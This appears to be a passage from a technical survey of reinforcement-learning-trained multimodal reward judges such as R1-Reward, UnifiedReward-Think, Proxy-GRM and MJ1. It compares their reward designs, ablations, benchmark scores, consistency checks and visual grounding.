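The filter can also remove many wrong traces at once, not just a lone error. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong verdict has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of right verdicts in the batch. This falls below −3 once p exceeds 0.9, so in a batch of 256 the filter discards every wrong trace whenever there are 25 or fewer. (The full reward has more than two levels, but the threshold hardly changes if nearly all the right verdicts agree with their traces.) From then on, training only reinforces what the model already does, and the model learns nothing from its remaining mistakes.

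Research on mathematical reasoning suggests that those mistakes are valuable. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared training models only on their wrong answers with training them only on their right ones. Models trained on wrong answers improved whether they had one try or many, and often matched those trained with PPO and GRPO. Training on right answers made models more accurate on the first try but worse when they had many tries, because their answers became less varied.

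*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the opposite choice to R1-Reward. When a model usually answers a question correctly, the method gives the right answers an advantage of zero and penalises only the failures. When the model usually fails, the method ignores the failures and rewards the rare successes. The paper's experiments support Zhang and colleagues on one point, though, because outputs with negative advantages caused most of the runaway growth in randomness that destabilises training.

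Capping the advantage at −3 would be a gentler way to handle an outlier, keeping the lone error in the update at a tolerable size. Another method, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation, which would give the error an advantage of about −1. Zhang and colleagues' objection that extreme values can then dominate when rewards vary widely is weak here, because R1-Reward's total reward always lies between 0 and 2.

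A better argument for the filter is that some labels are wrong. Once a judge agrees with more than 90% of the labels in a batch, the remaining disagreements are likely to include many of the mislabelled pairs, and a penalty of −16 would push the model hard towards a mistake. The filter discards informative errors along with bad labels, and it is unclear which are more common.

### Verdicts that contradict the reasoning

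The third problem, which Zhang and colleagues often saw during training, was that a trace supported one response but ended with the number of the other. For the chart pair, the trace might state that Response 1 is better because it reads the Q2 bar correctly, then end with the verdict "2".

A reward that depends only on the verdict doesn't penalise reasoning that contradicts it. If a trace favours the wrong response but the verdict happens to be right, training makes both more likely, and the model can learn to give verdicts that don't follow from its reasoning. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation. A judge has only two options, so a guess is right half the time.

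More training doesn't seem to fix the problem. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four multimodal models to answer questions about images, rewarding correct answers and the right format. They used GPT-5 to check whether the reasoning matched the answer in about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. Contradictions persisted throughout and often became more common. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which R1-Reward also started from, 8% to 16% of answers on five test sets didn't match the reasoning. When the two disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the reasoning. These models were answering questions, not judging responses, but the rewards worked in much the same way.

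Zhang and colleagues added a consistency reward, which here means a reward for a verdict that agrees with the trace. A second copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads the trace and the verdict and checks whether they match. The total is

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

where each term is 1 or 0. "Result" is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and "format" is 1 if the output uses the tags correctly. The last column below gives the reward if the three terms were simply added with the same weights.

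| Verdict | Agrees with trace | Format correct | Reward | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | No | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Yes | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | No | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Yes | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only when the verdict is wrong but agrees with the trace. Under the simple sum, a judge could score 1.0 by arguing for the wrong response and then choosing it. Because the formula multiplies consistency by the result, agreement adds to the reward only when the verdict is right. This avoids a danger Cao and colleagues warn about, that a model may put agreement between its reasoning and answer ahead of getting the answer right if the consistency reward dominates.

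The multiplication also weakens the pressure to be consistent. Suppose the model has written a trace in favour of Response 1, and the probability that Response 1 is better is q. With correct formatting, following the trace earns 0.5 + 1.5q on average and contradicting it earns 1.5 − q, so following it is better when q is above 0.4. The threshold would be 0.5 without a consistency reward and 0.25 with the simple sum. The model therefore still gains by contradicting its trace when the trace is likely enough to be wrong, but it can earn the full 2.0 only if both the trace and the verdict favour the better response.

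Early in training, verdicts that contradict their traces can become more likely, because an output's advantage depends on whether its reward is above or below the batch average. If every output has the right format and nearly every right verdict agrees with its trace, the average is about 0.5 + 1.5p, where p is the share of right verdicts. A right verdict that contradicts its trace earns 1.5, which is above the average until p reaches about two thirds. Until then, training reinforces these outputs, though less than consistent ones. Late in training, the advantage filter can also set the penalty for contradictions to zero, which happens if every verdict in a batch is right and fewer than a tenth contradict their traces.

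Other papers also tie consistency to correctness. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) gives a consistency bonus to accurate outputs whose reasoning makes the answer more probable than competing outputs' reasoning does. It measures that probability with a slowly updated copy of the model, so it needs no separate checker. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shuffles the answer options and checks whether the model's original reasoning still leads to the same answer.

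Cao and colleagues instead reward consistency even when the answer is wrong, but they compute the advantage for consistency separately so that it can't outweigh the reward for accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of contradictory answers on a mathematics test fell from 15.8% to 8.3%, and accuracy rose from 13.0% to 17.0%. For a 2-billion-parameter model, contradictions on the same test increased and accuracy fell. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write reasoning with too little content for a consistency check to improve.

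These rewards measure whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is true, so a trace that misreads the Q2 bar can still receive the full reward of 2.0.

### What each repair contributed

Zhang and colleagues call the method with all three changes StableReinforce. They removed the numerical repairs one at a time and tested each version on VL-RewardBench. The figures are percentages.

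| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 59.92 | 72.27 | 60.01 | 64.80 |
| StableReinforce without the clamp | 62.06 | 77.44 | 61.23 | 67.36 |
| StableReinforce without the filter | 63.43 | 77.45 | 62.38 | 68.96 |
| Full StableReinforce | 63.84 | 85.71 | 64.78 | 71.92 |
| Reinforce++ | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 7.1 points over the cold-start model. Removing the clamp lowered it by 4.6 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 3.0. Training kept going with either the clamp or the filter alone, but plain Reinforce++ collapsed at around step 150. Its loss stopped being a valid number, and its outputs grew to the maximum length and became garbled.

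With 1,250 pairs and scores near 70%, sampling error is about 2.5 points either way. The total gain from reinforcement learning is much larger than that, but the 1.6-point difference between the two partial versions is weak evidence about which repair matters more.

The overall scores don't quite fit the category scores. Weighting the categories by their number of pairs gives the full model 77.2%, not the reported 71.92%, and gives the other three versions about 67%, 71% and 72%. One set of figures must contain an error or use a different calculation. The versions rank in the same order either way, but with the weighted scores the gain from reinforcement learning would be larger, at almost 10 points.

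Most of the gain is in the hallucination category, where the score rose by 13 points, compared with 4 to 5 in the other two. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that RLAIF-V, one of R1-Reward's training sources, was built with hallucination in mind, so the training data suits this part of the test. But the data can't explain the whole result, because a scalar reward model trained on it scored only 56.03% on hallucination.

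The ablation has no row for the consistency reward. Zhang and colleagues treat this reward as necessary, writing that without it the models hallucinated so much that stable evaluation was difficult. They don't report how many points it adds or how often the finished model's verdicts still contradict its reasoning traces.

Reinforcement learning also made the model's outputs about 15% shorter than the base model's, although the reward has no term for length. One possible reason is that longer comparisons have more chances for error, so shorter ones receive higher rewards on average. When either numerical repair was missing, the outputs didn't settle at a shorter length.

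### Results in points

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench over the best earlier models. These are relative gains, equal to 5.6 and 10.3 percentage points. The table gives R1-Reward's results from a single pass, without voting over several sampled traces, which can improve them. The last column shows the best general-purpose model in the comparison. The general-purpose models compared all date from early 2025 or before.

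| Test set and measure | R1-Reward | MM-RLHF-Reward | IXC-2.5-Reward | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 71.92 | 50.15 | 65.80 | 67.20 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 71.44 | 51.01 | 70.00 | 66.53 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 71.9 (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc | 80.59 | 82 | 71.18 | 82.35 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
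| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 54.35 | 63 | 50.00 | 65.22 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward's overall accuracy is 5.6 points higher than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 66.31%, and 4.7 points higher than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On macro accuracy, R1-Reward is only 1.4 points ahead of IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar model that does far better on general questions (84.70% against 63.84%) and far worse on hallucination. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists another scalar model of the same size, Skywork-VL-Reward, at 72.98% overall and 68.82% macro. By the published figures, Skywork-VL-Reward beats R1-Reward on overall accuracy but trails it on macro accuracy.

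R1-Reward's lead on Multimodal RewardBench is more convincing. The benchmark's pairs come from more than ten older test sets, which Zhang and colleagues say overlap little with their training data. The 82.2% is a plain average of seven category scores, and R1-Reward has the best score in five of them, not all seven as the paper claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ahead on knowledge (78.1% against 74.9%), and three of the general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, are slightly ahead on short visual questions. R1-Reward scores 99.6% on safety but gets only 24 of the 32 safety pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench right, so the near-perfect score may reflect easy questions more than a general grasp of safety.

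A single pass of R1-Reward trails the older MM-RLHF model on only one test set, MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The gap is about three pairs out of 170 in Acc, which could easily be chance, and four prompts out of 46 in Acc+. Zhang and colleagues point out that the older model trained on data very similar to the test, but so did R1-Reward, which used more than 100,000 pairs from the same dataset.

The category scores suggest that a lack of video training data is another reason. R1-Reward orders 18 of the 25 video pairs correctly, against 22 for the MM-RLHF model. R1-Reward's training data includes long-answer, short-answer, multiple-choice and safety pairs from the MM-RLHF dataset, but none from a video category. It also orders three fewer long-answer pairs correctly than the MM-RLHF model, but three more short-answer pairs, where that model's critiques were weakest.

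Judging two responses at a time may also hurt Acc+ in particular, because R1-Reward's verdicts, unlike the MM-RLHF model's scores, don't have to form a consistent ranking. R1-Reward might prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and it would then fail the prompt.

Later reasoning judges have overtaken R1-Reward. *Rationale Matters* (March 2026) reported 75.22% on VL-RewardBench and 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench for a judge that writes out its evaluation criteria. R1-Reward's training depends on labelled pairs with images, which are harder to obtain than text-only preference data. *MSRL* (2026) does most of its reinforcement learning on text-only data, and then needs far fewer multimodal pairs to adapt the judge to images.

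## Traces organised by scored dimensions and written criteria

R1-Reward needed a separate checking model to reward verdicts that agree with their traces. UnifiedReward-Think, from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gets this agreement from the format of the trace instead. The judge scores each candidate on several named dimensions, adds up the scores and chooses the candidate with the higher total.

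The dimensions depend on the task, and each is scored out of ten. For generated images, they are semantic consistency (how well the image matches its caption), aesthetics and authenticity. For generated videos, temporal coherence replaces aesthetics. For answers to questions about an image or video, the dimensions are semantic accuracy, factual correctness and clarity.

### Adding up the scores

One published example compares two generated images of a boy eating ramen in a restaurant. The judge gives Image 1 a 9 for semantic consistency, an 8 for aesthetics and a 9 for authenticity, for a total of 26. Image 2 gets 8, 7 and 7, for a total of 22, mainly because it focuses on the boy's face and its lighting is harsher. The trace ends with the two totals and the verdict that Image 1 is better.

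The format requires the verdict to agree with the scores, but the judge writes the totals and the verdict as ordinary text, and the training reward checks only the tags and the verdict. If the judge adds wrongly or picks the candidate with the lower total, it still gets the full reward as long as its verdict matches the label. These errors are easy to find, since a program can redo the addition. When the totals are equal, the scores don't determine the verdict, but the judge still has to name a winner.

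The format doesn't ensure that the scores match the image. In the chart example, a judge that misreads the Q2 bar as 60 might give Response 2 three 9s and Response 1 a 7, a 4 and an 8. Response 2 then wins by 27 to 19, a verdict that follows from the scores but is wrong. An unweighted sum can fail even when the judge reads the chart correctly. If Response 1 gets 8, 9 and 6 and Response 2 gets 8, 6 and 10, Response 2 wins by 24 to 23 because it reads more smoothly, despite its false figure.

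Wang and colleagues argue that checking the verdict implicitly validates the reasoning, because the verdict comes from the scores. Their argument applies only to the last step, from scores to verdict. A model can reach a verdict first and then produce scores to fit it, and errors on different dimensions can cancel out.

### Three stages of training

UnifiedReward-Think starts from UnifiedReward, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to judge images, videos and answers about them.

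The cold start uses only generated images. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 10,000 labelled pairs and kept the traces whose verdict matched the label. This left about 5,000, roughly as many as guessing would have left. The filter therefore probably kept many traces that were right by luck, although the counts are rounded and formatting errors may explain some of the losses.

This may matter little, because the cold start is only meant to teach the format. The model's accuracy fell slightly at this stage. With a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in place of GPT-4o, the finished judge scored 73.2% on VL-RewardBench instead of 73.8% and did slightly better on generated images.

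For rejection sampling, the model wrote its own traces for roughly 100,000 other pairs, covering generated images, generated videos, and answers about images and videos. It had seen example traces only for generated images, but it used the same format for the other tasks.

The pairs the model had judged wrongly went to the last stage, GRPO. The model wrote eight traces per pair, and each trace earned one point for correct tags and one for the right verdict. When the model has misjudged a pair once, it will often reach both right and wrong verdicts over eight attempts, which gives GRPO the variation it needs. Mislabelled pairs also end up in this group, as they do among the pairs that R1-Reward's developers selected for difficulty.

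The table shows accuracy in percent on VL-RewardBench and on the image and video parts of GenAI-Bench, leaving out ties.

| Version | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward (the starting model) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| After the cold start | 66.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 78.9 |
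| After GRPO (the finished judge) | 73.8 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.3 |
| Finished judge, answering without a trace | 73.1 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| GRPO with no traces at all | 69.0 | 67.4 | 71.3 | 78.4 |
| Traces, but no rejection sampling | 70.4 | not reported | 71.6 | 79.2 |

Rejection sampling added more than GRPO in every column, although Wang and colleagues credit GRPO with the largest gains. On overall accuracy, rejection sampling added 5.2 points and GRPO added 1.7.

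On VL-RewardBench, most of the improvement over the starting model is on hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose only from 65.1% to 66.0%. Using a better starting model helped more on reasoning pairs. A version of UnifiedReward-Think built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.2% on them and 75.9% overall. R1-Reward, which started from the same model, scored 4 points lower overall.

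### The same judge without its trace

When the finished judge gives its verdict without a trace, its overall accuracy drops from 73.8% to 73.1%, about nine pairs out of 1,250, and its macro accuracy from 72.3% to 71.3%. The trace adds 0.6 points on generated images and 0.7 on generated videos. Accuracy is higher with the trace in every case, but the differences are small.

Without the trace, the judge therefore keeps 5.6 of the 6.3 points that training added to its VL-RewardBench score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge has internalised the reasoning, but training on many more labelled pairs may also explain the gain.

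To separate the two explanations, the researchers used GRPO to train a version that never wrote traces. It reached 69.0%, 4.8 points below the finished judge, but it also skipped rejection sampling, the stage that had helped most. The traced version without rejection sampling reached 70.4%, so a fairer estimate of the gap is 1.4 points overall, with 0.3 points on generated images and 0.8 on generated videos. This comparison is still not quite equal, because only the traced version had a cold start. A better control would train a direct-verdict judge on the labels of the easier pairs before applying GRPO to the harder ones.

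### Criteria tested on a second model

UnifiedReward-Think uses largely the same dimensions for every prompt of a given type, though its instructions allow extra ones. Several judges from 2026 instead begin by writing criteria, usually called a rubric, for each prompt. A rubric for the chart question might give most of the weight to reading the bars correctly and little to style.

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can still favour a response first and write criteria to suit it. *Rationale Matters* addresses this by rewarding the criteria themselves. Its judge, Proxy-GRM, reads the image, the question and both responses, then writes criteria, an assessment against each criterion, and a verdict. During training, a second model called the proxy receives the same inputs and the criteria, but not the assessment or the verdict. The judge earns a reward if the proxy picks the response labelled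 as better.

The judge and the proxy both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote example outputs for about 60,000 pairs. Of the examples with the right verdict, 10,000 served as the judge's cold start and another 5,000 taught the proxy to apply criteria written by others. The judge then trained by GRPO on 35,000 harder pairs, while the proxy stayed fixed. The reward is

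reward = verdict + proxy + 0.5 × format.

"Verdict" is +1 if the judge is right and −1 if it is wrong, "proxy" scores the proxy's choice the same way, and "format" is 1 or 0. With correct formatting, an output earns 2.5 if both models are right, 0.5 if only one is, and −1.5 if neither is. The researchers also tried seven schemes in which the proxy's result changed the size of the verdict reward, and all did worse than the plain sum. They believe the sum keeps the two signals separate. But GRPO turns the total into one advantage for the whole output, so rewarding useful criteria can also reinforce a wrong verdict that follows them.

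| Version of Proxy-GRM | VL-RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 69.53 | 85.18 | 79.41 |
| GRPO without the proxy reward | 72.17 | 85.28 | 80.59 |
| GRPO with the proxy reward | 75.22 | 85.62 | 82.94 |

The proxy reward added 3 points on VL-RewardBench. It added only 0.3 on Multimodal RewardBench and four pairs out of 170 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. (The paper's main table gives 82.94 for the version without the proxy reward on the last test, but its category scores add up to 80.59.)

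In the ablation in *Rationale Matters*, adding the proxy reward mainly helped the judge on general pairs, where its score rose from 61.83% to 68.46%. On hallucination pairs, the score rose only from 92.41% to 93.08%. The ablation therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the proxy reward makes the criteria especially sensitive to factual errors. *Rationale Matters* bases that suggestion on a comparison with R1-Reward, which scores 85.71% on hallucination pairs.

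These category scores also explain why R1-Reward's overall score didn't seem to fit its own category scores. Proxy-GRM's percentages are exact fractions of 482 general, 448 hallucination and 317 reasoning pairs, whereas Li and colleagues counted 183, 749 and 318. R1-Reward's scores fit a split of 484, 448 and 318, which gives exactly the 71.92% overall that Zhang and colleagues reported. Proxy-GRM and R1-Reward therefore both seem to count about 300 of the original hallucination pairs as general ones. Their overall scores are still comparable with older results, unlike their macro accuracies and category scores.

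The proxy in *Rationale Matters* sees the image and both responses as well as the rubric, although the abstract describes the rubric as its only evidence. The proxy can therefore reach the right verdict while ignoring useless criteria, and the judge is rewarded anyway. This may be why better judges don't always make better proxies. UnifiedReward-Think is a stronger judge than an earlier UnifiedReward model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, but using it as the proxy led to a score of 73.14% on VL-RewardBench, against 74.98% with the earlier model. Giving Proxy-GRM's own proxy a round of reinforcement learning also lowered the score, from 75.22% to 73.38%. The paper's explanation is that models rewarded only for verdicts stop following the criteria faithfully. Rewarding the judge for the difference between the proxy's accuracy with and without the criteria would test more directly whether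 the criteria help.

The researchers also gave the finished criteria to models that had not helped write them. Each row shows one such model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Model applying the criteria | Its own criteria | Proxy-GRM's, trained without the proxy reward | Proxy-GRM's, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.89 | 52.33 | 54.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.30 | 66.37 | 66.80 |
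| UnifiedReward (supervised version) | 63.56 | 67.84 | 69.86 |

Proxy-GRM's criteria help other models, but most of the benefit remains without the proxy reward, which adds between 0.4 and 2 points. The supervised UnifiedReward model scores 66.10% without any criteria, which is higher than when it writes its own.

It is less clear why the criteria help. Proxy-GRM writes them after reading both responses, so they can reveal which one it prefers. The next model could work out which response to choose from a criterion such as "states that the rise from Q2 is 15 units". That criterion would pass the proxy's test and raise accuracy in the table above without being a general standard for judging answers.

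The paper claims the best results, but its comparison includes the version of UnifiedReward-Think that scored 73.8% and omits the one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 75.9%, slightly above Proxy-GRM's 75.22%. Proxy-GRM did use less data, about 50,000 pairs including those for the proxy.

### Criteria written before the video is seen

*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for generated video that writes its criteria before it receives the video, so it can't fit them to the candidate. The model first reads only the text prompt and the quality to be judged, such as lighting or action, and writes several themes, each with a weight and scoring tips. It then scores one video from 1 to 5 on each theme.

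Here a program calculates each theme's score by averaging the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the theme's score is 4.2. The video's final score is a weighted sum of the theme scores, so the final score always agrees with them.

To train the model to write criteria, Tang and colleagues sample several rubrics for the same prompt and use each to score a preferred and a rejected video. The main part of a rubric's reward is the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from these scores, that the preferred video beats the other. Scores of 4.2 and 3.4 give 0.69, while 3.9 and 3.8 give 0.52. Using the same reward for the scoring step would be risky, because the model could raise it by exaggerating every gap between scores. Tang and colleagues instead train the scoring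 step to produce gaps that match those between human ratings.

Training used only 480 pairs, 30 for each of 16 qualities. The finished model's scores had a correlation of 0.530 with human ratings, compared with 0.439 for a model trained on the same pairs without criteria. A version in which only the scoring step was trained, with fixed criteria, reached 0.456. Most of the gain therefore came with the stage that trains the model to write criteria. That stage also trains the scoring step further, so the learned criteria may not account for all of that gain.

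Adding criteria to a judge without further training has mixed effects. Tang and colleagues found that criteria spread Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores more widely but lowered its accuracy on 240 pairs from 79.5% to 75.4%. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports gains of 1.7 to 6.3 points for such judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its method uses a model to draft criteria from labelled pairs and keeps those that reproduce the label. It then merges them into one rubric for a whole task, so the gains don't depend on writing new criteria for each prompt.

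### Rewards for more than the verdict

*RubricRM* trains its judge on the scores for each dimension as well as the final choice. For each prompt, the judge writes dimensions, their weights and a description of each score level, then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each dimension.

| Dimension | Weight | Reference scores (A, B) | Judge's scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.4 | 1, 4 | 0, 4 |
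| Thematic depiction | 0.3 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Structural integrity | 0.3 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

The reference totals are 1.6 for A and 2.5 for B, and the judge's are 0.6 and 3.1. Both favour B, so the judge would receive full reward if only the verdict counted, even though it ranks A and B in the wrong order on the second dimension.

RubricRM's reward compares the gap between A and B on each dimension with the reference gap. It cuts the credit for a dimension to 10% if the judge favours the wrong image, and to 60% if only one of the two gaps is zero. In this example the reward is 0.63 out of 1, and without the cut it would be 0.80.

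These comparisons require the judge to use the same dimensions as the reference, so the researchers supply the criteria during reinforcement learning, and this stage trains only the scoring. The judge learns to write criteria earlier, by imitating Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the human label before writing its criteria and scores. The reference scores are therefore Gemini's explanation of an answer it had been given, and they may misdescribe the images.

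Learning from these written examples still worked better than learning from the labels alone. On the image generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 70.1% after supervised training on full rubrics and 65.1% after training on the same pairs with only the labels, while the 9-billion-parameter version scored 70.3% and 66.4%. Reinforcement learning then added 0.4 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. On one image editing test, however, the smaller model did better with labels alone, scoring 85.4% compared with 83.3%.

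UnifiedReward-Flex, the successor to UnifiedReward-Think, rewards the quality of the whole trace. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes the older model's criteria as a fixed checklist. UnifiedReward-Flex keeps three standard dimensions but fills them with details that suit the prompt, and adds dimensions where needed. For a picture of a child healing a wounded mythical beast, it adds one for narrative and interaction.

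After supervised training on 90,000 traces written by GPT-5.2, UnifiedReward-Flex writes two traces for each new pair. If only one reaches the right verdict, training makes that trace more likely relative to the other. If both are right, GPT-5.2 picks the one with better reasoning, and people check its choice. On the same image generation test, accuracy was 67.5% before training on these comparisons, 68.4% after training only on those between a right and a wrong verdict, and 69.2% after training on both kinds. UnifiedReward-Think scored 66.0%.

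UnifiedReward-Flex also drops UnifiedReward-Think's step of adding up scores. It names a winner on each dimension and then an overall winner, without a stated rule for combining the dimension results. If four dimensions split two against two, those results don't determine the overall winner.

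## Keeping the reasoning tied to the image or video

A reward model can apply sensible criteria and add up its scores correctly but still misdescribe the image. Longer reasoning traces increase this risk because a model tends to attend less to the image as it generates more text.

When a multimodal model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives a weight to every earlier text and image token, and these weights sum to one. The image has a fixed number of tokens, so its share of the weight tends to shrink as the text grows, as *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) explains. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the question and responses take up 250. If the model spread its attention evenly, the image would get 80% of the weight at the start of the reasoning and 50% after 750 tokens of reasoning.

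Measurements on real models also show attention to the image declining. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that it had dropped sharply by about 20% of the way through the output. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked eight newer models on four sets of image questions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text rose.

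Attention weights don't prove that the image affects the answer, so Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted all the image tokens partway through generation. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

| Image deleted after | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | HallusionBench (illusions and hallucination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 | 73.9 |
| 100 tokens | 69.9 | 42.9 | 73.6 |
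| 200 tokens | 71.7 | 49.1 | 73.9 |
| Never | 72.3 | 50.9 | 73.8 |

The model did almost as well when the image was removed after 200 tokens. This is partly because few HallusionBench answers seem to have run that long, and removing the image can't change an answer that has already ended. But the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family lost almost 6 points on LogicVista when the image was removed at that point.

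Falling attention therefore does little harm if the model has already written down what it needs from the image, so the order of a judge's trace matters. A judge that starts by reading the Q2 bar as 55 can use that number in later steps. But if it discusses the style of the two responses first and turns to accuracy 400 tokens later, it has to read the bar when its attention to the chart is weak.

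Models don't reliably correct this themselves. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested whether models actually check the image again when they write that they are doing so. They mostly continued from their earlier text, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. When the user explicitly told models to look again, accuracy returned almost to normal. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) likewise found that attention to the image jumped when the researchers reinserted the image, or inserted a prompt to look back at it, at regular intervals. A self-correction in a judge's trace is therefore weak evidence that the model looked at the image again.

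### A judge that barely needs the image

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, define the failure formally. Let p be the prompt, R_A and R_B the two responses, and π(s | …) the probability that the judge gives the scores s. Visual grounding failure occurs when the judge is right more often than chance and yet

π(s | p, R_A, R_B) ≈ π(s | p, R_A, R_B, with all images removed).

In the chart example, a judge that prefers Response 1 because it is shorter fits this definition. The judge would give the same scores without the chart, and it would be right whenever the shorter answer happened to be better.

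Many judges do almost as well without the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) removed the image from the input of six judges. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge test set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and two other judges did slightly better. On VL-RewardBench, no judge lost more than about 4 points.

Still, accuracy can stay stable while the score distribution changes. If removing the image reversed 100 right verdicts and 90 wrong ones in a set of 1,000 verdicts, accuracy would fall by only one point although 19% of the verdicts had changed. The formal definition requires comparing the judge's scores on each pair.

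### MJ1: observations before the verdict

MJ1, a reasoning judge from Haize Labs, has to describe the images at the start of its trace, when attention to them is highest. Its later steps refer back to that description. The table applies MJ1's five stages to the chart example.

| Stage | What MJ1 writes | Chart example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A description of each image | The bars stand at 40, 55, 70 and 60 |
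| Claims | The checkable statements in each response | Response 1: a rise of 15. Response 2: Q2 at 60, a rise of 10 |
| Verification | Whether each claim fits the observations | Response 1's claim fits. Response 2's claims about Q2 and the rise don't |
| Criteria | A comparison on criteria set for the task | Response 1 is more accurate, Response 2 reads more smoothly |
| Scores | A whole number from 1 to 10 for each response, with no ties | 9 and 4 |

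The chain ties the verdict to the observations, so the verdict is tied to the image only if those observations are correct. Although the model writes its observations first, it has already read both responses by then, so Response 2's figure of 60 could influence how it reads the bar.

Kumar and colleagues first tried the chain as a prompt, without training, on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They compared it with a prompt that simply asked the model to reason and choose, using 500 pairs from each of two Multimodal RewardBench 2 tasks. The chain raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning.

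These gains are small for samples of this size, since 1.7 points is only eight or nine pairs. In the paper's main results, the same untrained model scores 57.3% on the full reasoning task, which is higher than its score with either prompt on the 500 pairs. The chain prompt also lists criteria for the task, and the open-ended prompt apparently doesn't, so the criteria may explain some of the improvement.

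In Zou and colleagues' experiments, asking untrained judges to caption the image first changed their accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. When the judges instead corrected the two candidate answers against the image, merged them, and used the result as a reference, accuracy rose for all eight judges, by up to 9.8 points. A general caption can easily omit the detail in dispute, while checking the answers' claims leads the judge to it. So MJ1's claims and verification stages probably contribute more than its opening description.

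### What the swap test checks

MJ1's training starts with a cold start on traces from another model and continues with GRPO. The data comprises about 70,000 examples: 38,000 on image editing, 20,000 from RLAIF-V and 12,000 on generated images. The reward is a plain sum:

reward = format + correctness + consistency.

The format reward is up to 0.2, divided equally among 11 required tags. The correctness reward is 1 if the response labelled better gets the higher score. The consistency reward is 1 if the preference stays the same when the two responses swap places. If a program can't extract two valid scores, the whole reward is zero.

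To compute the consistency reward, the training code swaps the two responses in the prompt and exchanges every mention of A and B in the observations, claims and verification. It also deletes the criteria and scores, which the model then writes again. If the model preferred A before the swap, it should now prefer B, which is the same response under a new label. Regenerating only these last two stages takes less time than writing a second full trace.

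This reward reduced position bias. Without it, the model chose Response A about twice as often as Response B during training, although the labels were balanced. Adding the reward made the model choose each response nearly equally often.

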